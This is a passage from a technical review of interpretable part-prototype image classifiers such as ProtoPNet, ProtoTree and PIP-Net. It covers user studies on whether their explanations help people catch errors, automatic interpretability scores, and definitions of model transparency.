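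The difference between the columns indicates how well the explanations help people catch errors. ProtoPNet has the largest difference, so its explanations contain some information about whether the answer is right, but someone who relied on them would still accept more than half of the wrong answers. ProtoTree's explanations contain almost no such information. Across all its predictions, participants correctly judged whether the model was right 53.6% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. In another version of the study, they had to find the first step on the model's path that they disagreed with, and they did no better (52.8%). They evidently understood how a decision tree works, since they scored 86.5% on practice questions about a simple one. They probably had trouble judging whether a given part was present in the photograph.

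### Choosing among four explanations

When the model had classified the photograph correctly, participants in the distinction task picked the right prediction 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, all better than guessing. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype models on misclassified photographs. Across the distinction studies, including those with photographs of everyday objects, accuracy was only about 40%.

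So GradCAM, which produces a heat map after the model has made its prediction, did better than either model whose explanation is supposed to be its own computation. The ranking is rough because each method had its own interface and only ProtoTree's participants had to complete part of the model's reasoning. GradCAM's advantage also disappeared on photographs the model got wrong, where users most need help.

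People can apparently feel that they understand an explanation without being able to use it. After hearing how the method worked, participants rated their understanding of it at 3.7 on average, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better.

### What people would give up for an explanation

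At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a model that gave no explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had just seen. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2% more for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9% more for a self-driving car.

ProtoPNet easily meets this standard, losing at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy against an ordinary network with the same backbone. But the answers only measure how much people want explanations. The same people had just missed many errors when using the explanations, and they valued explanations most for the self-driving car, where a missed error could kill someone.

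Papers that introduce new models often also measure how much people like the explanations. *ProDG* (2026), which presents a method for generating prototypes, had volunteers rate from 1 to 5 how similar a prototype looked to the image and choose which of two explanations matched the image better. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a study of whether people see a consistent concept in each prototype, and acknowledges that clinical use would require a more complex study with protocols like HIVE's.

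### Whether people see the same likeness

HIVE also provided the first measurements of whether people find two patches similar when the network does, a question Hoffmann and colleagues had raised with examples. Participants rated the similarity of each match, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

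For ProtoPNet, the evidence is less clear than Kim and colleagues suggest. They report rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where a negative number means that people and the model agree. They conclude that there is a gap between the two because neither correlation is statistically significant. But their p-values match a sample of only ten data points, presumably the ten ranks of a species' prototypes, and with so few points even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant. People may therefore have agreed moderately with ProtoPNet's ranking.

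Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people disagree about what each point on the scale means. They also object that HIVE hid the similarity scores, which the model uses to decide. HIVE used ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can make a prototype appear to show a bird when the network was responding to the background at the edges. They also note that HIVE covered only two prototype models and one data set.

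Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype models on CUB, on photographs of cars, and on photographs of seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Four of the models were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool. The other two were Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have pieces that can shift relative to each other, and SPARROW, whose training discourages prototypes from resembling one another. All six used the same small backbone. The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who passed a qualification test. Participants saw an outline around the area with the strongest activation instead of a rectangle.

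In the first experiment, participants saw prototypes from two models side by side and judged whether each marked a relevant part of the subject. They could choose one, both or neither. In the second, they saw two pairs of patches, each with a prototype and the region of a new photograph that it matched, and judged whether the patches in each pair showed the same thing. The third experiment tested whether people could predict the model's answer. These are the shares of favourable judgments and of correct predictions:

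| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes as sensible pictures of a part, but they usually did not think a prototype resembled its match. Even for TesNet, the best model, they rejected more than half of the matches. The study may somewhat overstate how often people saw no resemblance, because the instructions also asked for the closer of the two pairs, and some participants may have left out a reasonable match shown beside a better one.

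This result strengthens the case against ProtoPNet. Hoffmann and colleagues had to alter photographs to produce their strange matches, but Davoodi and colleagues used ordinary photographs and unaltered models, and chose the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. If their figures are even roughly right, users would find many of the most important comparisons unconvincing.

A prototype may look unlike the regions it matches because it only has to be closer to photographs of its own class than to those of other classes, and it can do that without being very close to any of them. One TesNet labelled about 88% of the cat and dog photographs correctly with only seven prototypes, one for each group, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

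### Predicting the answer from the numbers

The high figures in the table's last column seem to show good simulatability. Participants saw a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes and the region that each one matched. Each prototype was labeled with its class, shown only as a number, and its score as a percentage of the highest score. They used this information to guess which class the model had chosen, and with ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time.

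Participants could have done this without looking at the pictures. If six of the ten prototypes carry the number 17 and also have the highest percentages, the answer is almost certainly class 17. The instructions told participants to look at the class numbers. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow the weighted sum in the last layer, but not that they find the pictured heads and wings meaningful. In the ProtoConcepts study, where people saw ProtoPNet's explanations for two species without the probabilities, they did no better than guessing. The two studies differ in other ways, but the most obvious explanation for the different results is that the useful information was in the numbers.

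Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to give the model's original answer. Most photographs met this condition for ProtoPNet. Dropping the weaker prototypes is a much easier test than the guarantee that Soria and colleagues looked for, but ProtoPool still failed it. On CUB, only 12% of its answers stayed the same with its ten strongest prototypes, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

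ProtoPool shares its prototypes among species, so a match with one prototype doesn't identify a single species, which makes individual answers harder to follow. Participants therefore saw three class numbers beside each prototype instead of one, and they correctly predicted fewer than half of ProtoPool's answers.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people to guess which of ten classes of everyday things a model's prototypes belonged to. People guessed correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree.

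ProtoTree did worse partly because the prototypes near the top of the tree are shared by many classes. On the path to "snowmobile", the prototypes would have suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. ProtoPNet's prototypes are easier to recognise because each belongs to a single class. Some of its snowmobile prototypes showed the entire vehicle, so a person could identify the class from just one of them.

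The same participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be totally useful for identifying the class. These figures are consistent with the 98%, because a person needs only one or two good pictures out of ten to guess the class, while the model adds up the scores of all ten. The study measured whether people recognise what a class looks like. The participants never saw the model classify a photograph, so they had no chance to predict its answers or catch its errors.

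### Nearest neighbours against heat maps

The best evidence for explanation by example comes from a study that used whole photographs rather than prototypes of parts. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people catch errors. The 320 participants saw a photograph, an ordinary network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, then decided whether the label was right. They also saw the class names, a short definition and three typical pictures of the class.

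One group received nothing more. The others also saw a heat map or the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest in the network's last layers. Two of the heat-map methods, GradCAM and extremal perturbation, explain the network's output. The third, salient-object detection, highlights the main object in the picture without using the network. The photographs being classified came either from ImageNet, where most classes are familiar, or from a collection of 120 dog breeds. The label was wrong for two thirds of them, and Nguyen and colleagues had slightly altered half of these mislabelled photographs to fool the network.

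| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detection | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours helped people more than any heat map, and the heat map that ignored the network did about as well as GradCAM. Eleven machine learning researchers did the same task, and the six shown neighbours also did better (76.7%) than the five shown GradCAM (68.0%). Neighbours can reveal an error by how they differ from the photograph. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, whereas a heat map would have highlighted the bird whether or not the label was right.

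On dogs, showing people neighbours made them less accurate than giving them no explanation. The drop in accuracy came from the altered photographs, where the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants accepted the wrong label. When Nguyen and colleagues considered only unaltered photographs and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, neighbours were again the best explanation. People who used them were then right 82.9% of the time, slightly above the 81.1% they would have reached by relying on the network's confidence.

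A neighbour thus helps people who can already see how two classes differ. This is a problem for prototype models, because their designers mostly test them on bird species that users can't tell apart. The neighbours in this study were also a post-hoc explanation, since the network did not use them to choose its label.

### Showing which parts match

Two of the same researchers later tested classifiers that do label photographs by their nearest neighbours. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, compared an ordinary network with a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier and two classifiers of their own, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. These two find the 50 training photographs nearest to the new one, then rank them again by how well five patches of each match patches of the new photograph. They assign the most common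 class among the top 20. Users see up to five neighbours from that class, with boxes marking the matching patches.

The task was again to accept or reject a label, this time with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A total of 709 people contributed usable results, about 60 for each explanation on each data set. On CUB, they did as follows (two of the figures follow from the overall averages):

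| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Matching patches (EMD-Corr) | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| Matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Unlike HIVE, this study had a comparison group that saw no explanation. That group rejected more wrong labels than people who saw plain neighbours, which suggests that the neighbours made wrong answers more convincing. The program chose the five photographs most similar to the new one, so they will look like it whether or not the label is right. However, each group saw labels from a different classifier, and some classifiers' errors may have been harder to spot than others'.

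Marking the patches, by contrast, improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw CHM-Corr's neighbours with boxes around the patches had an overall accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 65.7% for another group who saw the neighbours without boxes. They suggest that people became suspicious when a box marked a piece of background. If so, the boxes helped by revealing bad matches, which is roughly how ProtoPNet's designers hoped people would use its explanations.

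The benefit did not extend to ImageNet, where people with no explanation did best (81.6%) and the boxes made no clear difference. Even on CUB, the benefit depends on how common errors are. Half of the labels in the study were wrong, but these classifiers mislabel only about one CUB photograph in six or seven. At that rate, going by the figures in the table, people would judge about 87% of labels correctly with plain neighbours, 83% with no explanation, and only 81% with CHM-Corr's matching patches. Matching patches help people catch more errors but also lead them to reject more correct labels, which lowers accuracy more when most labels are right. A doctor might still prefer them if missing an error is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

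Nguyen and colleagues also tried letting the program decide the cases where it was confident and people decide the rest. On CUB, accuracy was 86.3% with CHM-Corr, but 87.5% with the ordinary network and no explanations.

### Doctors and medical students

Most medical studies of prototype explanations measure whether people approve of them. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for images of masses. She found them convincing in 89% of the cases the model classified as malignant, but in only 50% of those it classified as benign.

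In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Some prototypes came from a model that had learned them without labels, and others from a model trained on the diagnoses, as is usual. The students considered 91.4% of the label-free prototypes good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the others, and found the match between prototype and patient convincing in 82.9% of cases, compared with 67.9%. The p-values are the lowest possible with seven people, so all seven must have favoured the label-free prototypes on both questions.

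The model with the less popular prototypes was the more accurate of the two on this data set, which is further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how prototypes look to people. But Song and colleagues showed the students only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. A convincing match is desirable in those cases, but the study didn't include wrong diagnoses, where a convincing match is dangerous.

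Clinicians may also like explanations without trusting the system. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. They saw five kinds of explanation, including one based on examples. They generally favoured explanations but remained sceptical of the system.

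The most informative clinical study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), measured both what clinicians felt and what they did. It adapted a part-prototype model to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated ages for 65 images in each of three stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and its explanation in the third.

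| | Alone | With the estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Seeing the model's estimate greatly reduced the clinicians' errors. Their errors fell by another 1.4 days when the explanation was added, but this could easily be due to chance, or to practice, because the explanations came last. The clinicians' confidence in their own answers rose slightly but reliably in the third stage, while their trust in the model did not change significantly. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. However, they do not normally judge a fetus's age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

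Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They measured reliance by how far clinicians moved from their first estimate towards the model's. For example, a sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has moved 65% of the way. Clinicians moved 65% of the way on average when they saw only the model's estimate and 71% when they also saw explanations, a difference again within the range of chance. Because more reliance is better only if the model is right, the researchers also counted how often clinicians relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or ignored it when it was further away. This measure, the study's nearest equivalent to catching errors, rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, also too small a change to be reliable. With only ten participants, the study could have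 missed a modest benefit.

The averages also hide large differences between clinicians. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, but they could say this only after using them. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have picked those people in advance.

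## Measures of interpretability and their disagreements

In the ultrasound study, ten clinicians went through three rounds of 65 images, but it remained unclear whether one model's explanations helped. Most designers of prototype models skip such studies and report scores that a program can compute, such as the number of prototypes or how often a prototype matches the same body part. These scores take little effort to produce, but they often rank the same models differently.

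### Experts, lay people or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can explain or present things "in understandable terms to a human". This definition doesn't specify who the human is or what they need to understand. They find little agreement on how to measure interpretability, and complain that researchers mostly rely on knowing an interpretable model when they see one. The paper divides the evidence for interpretability into three levels.

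In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a simpler part of it. The ultrasound study nearly qualifies, since most of its participants were sonographers who estimated the ages of real fetuses. Doshi-Velez and Kim say such a study should also measure how much an explanation from another person helps, which here would mean giving sonographers a colleague's reasons.

A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. For example, Davoodi and colleagues asked online workers to predict a model's answer from its ten strongest prototypes. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a proxy without anyone looking at the explanations. The proxy is a number that is supposed to rise or fall with interpretability, such as the count of nonzero weights in PIP-Net.

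Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model is interpretable. They also accept proxies when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. In one of their examples, a model that uses five features and a model that uses five prototypes both have a size of five, but without experiments nobody knows whether they are equally easy to understand.

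### Checking which part a prototype matches

The simplest proxy for interpretability is size, measured as the number of prototypes either in the whole model or involved in a single answer. Neither measure accounts for duplicates. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) cites a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes were identical or looked alike.

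Purity, which checks a prototype's ten best matches, doesn't penalise duplicates either. A model can score 1 with a hundred prototypes that all match heads. Nauta and Seifert therefore also recommend the reverse measure, which checks whether all the patches that show one concept match the same prototype.

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that use every test photograph of a prototype's species instead of the ten best matches. For each photograph, a program enlarges the prototype's activation map, draws a box of fixed size around the highest point, and lists the labelled parts inside it. The prototype counts as consistent if at least one part appears in the box in a large enough share of the photographs, with the threshold chosen in advance, say 0.85. If a species has 30 test photographs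 and the box contains the beak in 27 of them, the eye in 24 and a wing in 6, the shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so the prototype passes because of the beak. The model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that pass.

For the stability score, the program adds noise to each photograph and makes the list again. The noise is either random or designed to disturb the activation map. If the list stays exactly the same in 21 of the 30 photographs, the prototype scores 0.7. The model's score is the average over all prototypes.

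Because of how the two scores are defined, a prototype can do well on either one without picking out a particular part of the bird. A box as large as the bird would always contain the beak, so every prototype would be consistent. A prototype that always matched empty sky would have an empty list before and after the noise, so it would be perfectly stable, though not consistent. The program also uses the enlarged grid to find the part, and the section "Whether the patches shown account for the decision" gave reasons to doubt that this grid shows where a match comes from.

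As an indication of current levels, the model in *OPAL* scored 50.5 for consistency on CUB, meaning that about half of its prototypes failed the consistency test, and 75.9 for stability. Both scores were the second best in the paper's comparison. The model's designers tested it on five image datasets but could compute these scores only on CUB, because the other four have no part labels, and they warn against generalising from CUB.

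### Training the same model twice

Another measure is whether a second training run produces the same explanations. Nauta and Seifert recommend retraining the model with different random starting weights or the photographs in a different order, then comparing the results.

Prototypes are hard to compare between training runs because a prototype in one run has no particular counterpart in another. Existing checks use summaries instead. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined how ProtoPool's prototypes were distributed among classes and found negligible differences between runs. Two copies of the model could have similar distributions and still give a user different reasons for the same photograph, which is the problem Elhadri and colleagues describe.

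Programmers can remove most of the randomness from training, though training then takes somewhat longer. A second run then repeats the first, but a different starting point might still have led to different prototypes and an equally accurate model.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and Seifert organise these checks with the Co-12 framework, a list of twelve properties that Nauta and other colleagues had drawn up for explanations in general. For part-prototype models, the list looks roughly like this:

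| Property | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match the computation? | Delete patches in order of importance |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Have people predict the output from it |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Train the model again |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Add slight noise |
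| Contrastivity | Does it separate this answer from others? | Compare where different prototypes match |
| Covariate complexity | How hard are its features to understand? | Measure purity |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Count the prototypes |
| Composition | How does it present its content? | Compare two layouts |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain the answer is? | Try unfamiliar images |
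| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Study users at work |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? | Compare with labelled parts |
| Controllability | Can a user change it? | Let users switch off prototypes |

Consistency in this list means agreement between explanations for the same input, including between training runs. Despite its name, the consistency score of Huang and colleagues concerns the features themselves and falls under covariate complexity.

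Nauta and Seifert say that part-prototype models satisfy correctness, completeness and contrastivity largely by design, because the model is its own explanation. They acknowledge that the correctness of the prototype pictures still needs testing, and that the explanation deliberately leaves out the backbone's calculations. With these exceptions, the claim covers little more than the final sum, where hardly anyone disputes it. Their list of twelve properties is more useful for identifying what a paper has not tested. A designer who reports only size and purity has covered two of the twelve, or perhaps three, since purity also bears on coherence.

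Measures of interpretability also disagree when people judge the features. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues on learned visual concepts, in which participants picked the image that did not belong to a concept and were right at least 97% of the time. But when participants had to name the same concepts in one word, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

### Birds with known parts

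Explanations are hard to test on photographs of real birds because nobody knows which parts a network relied on. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) therefore introduced 50 computer-generated species of cartoon-like birds. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert labelled 97.4% of the test images correctly, so the task is solvable.

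The program can redraw the same bird without its beak. Blacking out pixels in a photograph produces a picture unlike any the network was trained on, so the network may respond more to the black area than to the missing part. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

One test measures completeness, meaning how many of the parts needed to identify a species an explanation highlights. If only one species combines a certain beak with a certain tail, those two parts are enough to identify it. An explanation for that species that highlights the tail and the feet includes one of the two parts and scores 0.5. When several sets of parts would be enough, the program uses the set that gives the best score. An explanation could get a perfect score by highlighting the whole bird, so another test penalises irrelevant parts.

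To measure correctness, the program removes one part at a time and records how much the network's output for the species falls. It then checks how closely these drops correlate with the importance the explanation gave each part. To measure contrastivity, it checks whether explanations for different species highlight the parts typical of each.

Hesse and colleagues applied the tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. To compare prototypes with heat maps, they had to convert every explanation into a list of how important each part is. They acknowledge that there may be no single right way to do this, and that comparisons between types of explanation are therefore not entirely fair.

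They also acknowledge that removing single parts treats each part as if it worked alone. If a network can recognise a species from either the beak or the tail, removing one changes little, so both would be scored as unimportant. An explanation that correctly included the beak and the tail would get a poor score. Still, the importances come from changes to the bird itself, which is better evidence than the overlap between a patch and a label that the network never used.

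### Three models and 22 measures

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, scored ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, 13 of them new. They used CUB and three other collections of photographs, one of cars and two of animals. The first animal collection has ten kinds of animals, with different surroundings in the training and test photographs. The second has 50 kinds, and the models had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of the kind of animal.

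These are some of the results. "Animals" refers to the collection with ten kinds, and the alteration in the bird rows combined slight changes in brightness, contrast and colour with noise, blur and mild compression:

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: accuracy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Cars: prototypes in the model | 1,960 | 201 | 514 |
| Cars: prototypes present in one image | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
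| Animals: accuracy | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Animals: prototypes in the model | 50 | 50 | 214 |
| Animals: prototypes present in one image | 15.6 | 3.4 | 70.8 |
| Birds: change in score after alteration | 16.9% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Birds: change in rank after alteration | 10.9 places | 2.4 places | 0.9 places |

On cars, ProtoPool has the fewest prototypes in total, while PIP-Net uses the fewest to explain a single answer. On animals, PIP-Net has the most prototypes by both measures, probably more because of the set-up than because of anything the models learned. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool started with few prototypes because there were few classes, whereas PIP-Net starts with one for every channel of its backbone, whatever the task.

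In the bird rows, ProtoPNet does better than ProtoPool on score changes but worse on rank changes. However, ProtoPNet ranks 2,000 prototypes and ProtoPool only about 200. ProtoPNet's shift of 10.9 places is about 0.5% of its list, while ProtoPool's shift of 2.4 places is about 1.2% of its list, so ProtoPNet also does better on rank changes relative to list length.

PIP-Net does best on most of the measures, but its design favours it on some of them. One is the angular distance between the embeddings that best match different prototypes, which on CUB was close to its maximum for PIP-Net and close to zero for the other two models. PIP-Net's softmax pushes each patch's embedding towards a value of 1 for one prototype and 0 for the rest, so embeddings that match different prototypes are nearly at right angles. The result confirms that the softmax works, but it is weak evidence that the prototypes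 stand for separate, meaningful parts, as Schlinge and colleagues conclude. PIP-Net is also trained to be steady under slight alterations, and this steadiness did not protect it from the larger hue shifts in the LucidPPN experiments.

Measures of where the prototypes match gave different results. ProtoPNet's matches overlapped least with the background and ProtoPool's most. The three models scored nearly the same on another measure, which subtracts the average relevance of pixels outside the bird from the average inside it. The overlap also depends on how one draws the match. Schlinge and colleagues used prototypical relevance propagation, which highlights many small regions, whereas enlarging the grid highlights bigger ones.

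All three models scored poorly on consistency, even PIP-Net, which had scored high on purity. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to the choice of images. Purity uses only a prototype's ten best matches, while their version of consistency uses every test image in which the prototype is among the five strongest. PIP-Net's prototypes apparently match the same body part when the match is nearly perfect, but different parts when it is weaker. Users looking at ordinary photographs will often see weaker matches, so consistency seems the more useful measure for them.

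Even ProtoPNet's final sum was not always readable. On the animal attributes, only 18% of its last-layer weights were zero or negligible, and there were nearly as many negative weights as positive ones (a ratio of 0.95). Chen and colleagues' method for removing background prototypes also did little to reduce the overlap with the background.

These comparisons may be unfair to ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. On birds and cars, both models were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than in the original papers. Schlinge and colleagues had halved the length of the embeddings because training was unstable, and on CUB the prototypes of a single species pointed in almost the same direction. Some of the scores may therefore describe models that had not trained properly. Schlinge and colleagues also report no variation in PIP-Net's accuracy or size across four runs on cars and animals. Separately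 trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures may come from a single run.

### What each score takes for granted

Which of the two counts of prototypes matters more depends on who the explanation is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone at a patient's bedside has little time and needs a reason for one decision, while someone looking for discrimination may have hours and wants to know the model's general patterns. On the car figures, the person at the bedside would prefer PIP-Net and the person looking for discrimination would prefer ProtoPool.

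Other scores depend on similar decisions. Purity and consistency favour prototypes that correspond to a labelled body part over those that correspond to, for instance, a colour. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) presents ProtoScore, a benchmark that averages several properties into one score. It is based on the assumption that prototypes should represent the whole data set, and it excludes methods that choose them near the boundary between classes. However, a user who wants to know how two species of sparrow differ might learn most from borderline cases. ProtoScore also computes its scores in the latent space, whose distances critics say people cannot interpret.

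Designers can also aim at a score directly. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a single prototype for "sun or dog", which makes a model smaller but harder to understand. Huang and colleagues built a model to raise consistency and stability, partly by making the deep layers keep the spatial layout of the shallow ones. They trained it without part labels, so it did not learn the labels used to compute the scores, and keeping matches in place is a sensible goal. But a model can score higher without its explanations being part of its computation. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) adds prototypes to a network after training and reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier part-prototype networks on four backbones. The method used three prototypes per class, and the paper states that more would have widened the lead, so the score also depends on the number of prototypes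 counted.

The most serious problem is that researchers have seldom checked the scores against what people can do. Nauta and Seifert report that automatic measures correlate poorly with behaviour in user studies. ProtoPNet ranks above ProtoPool on purity, and ProtoPool above ProtoTree, but participants in a study by Davoodi and colleagues accepted ProtoTree's prototypes far more often than those of the other two. This comparison is rough because the purity study and the user study each trained their own models. People's opinions of explanations are not a reliable substitute for testing what they can do with them. In a study of prototypes for text and tables, participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's behaviour.

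Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting results in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for the properties that predict success. Every cell would need its own experiment, which they concede would be expensive.

Designers have meanwhile continued to choose which measures to use and to add new ones. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses some of the measures in Schlinge and colleagues' published software, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) combines FunnyBirds and purity with the spatial misalignment benchmark. *Diverse by Design* introduces new scores, arguing that no existing one directly assesses whether prototypes are redundant. That seems overstated, since Schlinge and colleagues had already measured the distances between prototypes of the same class. With so many scores available, a designer can usually find some on which a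 new model outperforms earlier ones.

### Using a score to refute a claim

Huang and colleagues defend automatic scores on the grounds that studies with people are expensive, subjective and hard to reproduce. Anyone with the model and the labelled photographs can recompute a consistency score and should get the same number. That is an advantage over asking 50 online workers, whose answers will vary with the instructions and the page layout.

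Proxies are also better at refuting claims than at confirming them. If a designer says that a prototype stands for the wing, but its best matches mostly show heads and feet, the claim is false. No experiment with users is needed, because the claim is about the prototype, not its effect on people. Similarly, removing a part from a synthetic bird can show that an explanation left out something the network needed. But a poor score refutes only the claim it tests, so matches showing heads and feet would not refute a claim that the prototype stands for a colour.

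Interpretability measures that don't need human participants are most useful during development. OPAL's designers could not have learned from accuracy alone how much its prototypes depended on the two components they removed, and recruiting sonographers to test every such variant would be impractical.

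## Whether explanation by neighbours is transparency

Researchers can use a score to check that a prototype's best matches are heads and not wings, but not to decide whether showing users a similar case makes a program transparent. That depends partly on which of several definitions of "transparent" they use. The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same three classifiers.

The first is the clinic's program for breast lumps, which finds the earlier case nearest in width and border score and outputs that case's label. Suppose the clinic now has 40 cases on file. The second program uses the same two features and the same distance, but it has a million cases and outputs the most common label among the five nearest. The third is ProtoPNet, with its 2,000 bird prototypes.

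### Computing with neighbours or illustrating with them

All three programs use stored items to assign labels, but many other programs that display neighbours don't. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) proposed a way to explain neural networks and decision trees by example, although neither kind of model compares new cases with past ones. The method uses the trained model to measure how similar the new case is to each training case, then shows the user the most similar ones. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) likewise added supporting cases to predictions from models that provide no explanation.

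Deleting the cited case and running the program again distinguishes the two arrangements. In the clinic, the next-nearest case then determines the label, which may change. In ProtoPNet, deleting the stored head that scored 6.499 lowers the total for "red-bellied woodpecker" by 6.499 if the head's weight is 1. With Caruana and colleagues' method, the network's weights stay unchanged, so the user sees a different illustration of the same label. The deleted case may have influenced those weights during training, as all the others did, but the program did not choose it for its influence.

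Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists explanation by example among post-hoc methods, such as explaining that a tumour was classified as malignant because the model represents it as similar to certain other tumours. He describes a procedure from 1999 in which a network first produces a label and a program then finds the training examples closest to the input in the network's hidden layers. His reason for calling this post-hoc does not apply to a classifier that gets its label from the neighbours. He mentions the Bayesian Case Model in the same passage, but only as related work, so it is unclear where he would put a model that computes with cases.

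### What the definitions ask for

Lipton distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, which he divides into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training well enough to prove, for instance, that it will always reach a single solution. He adds that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

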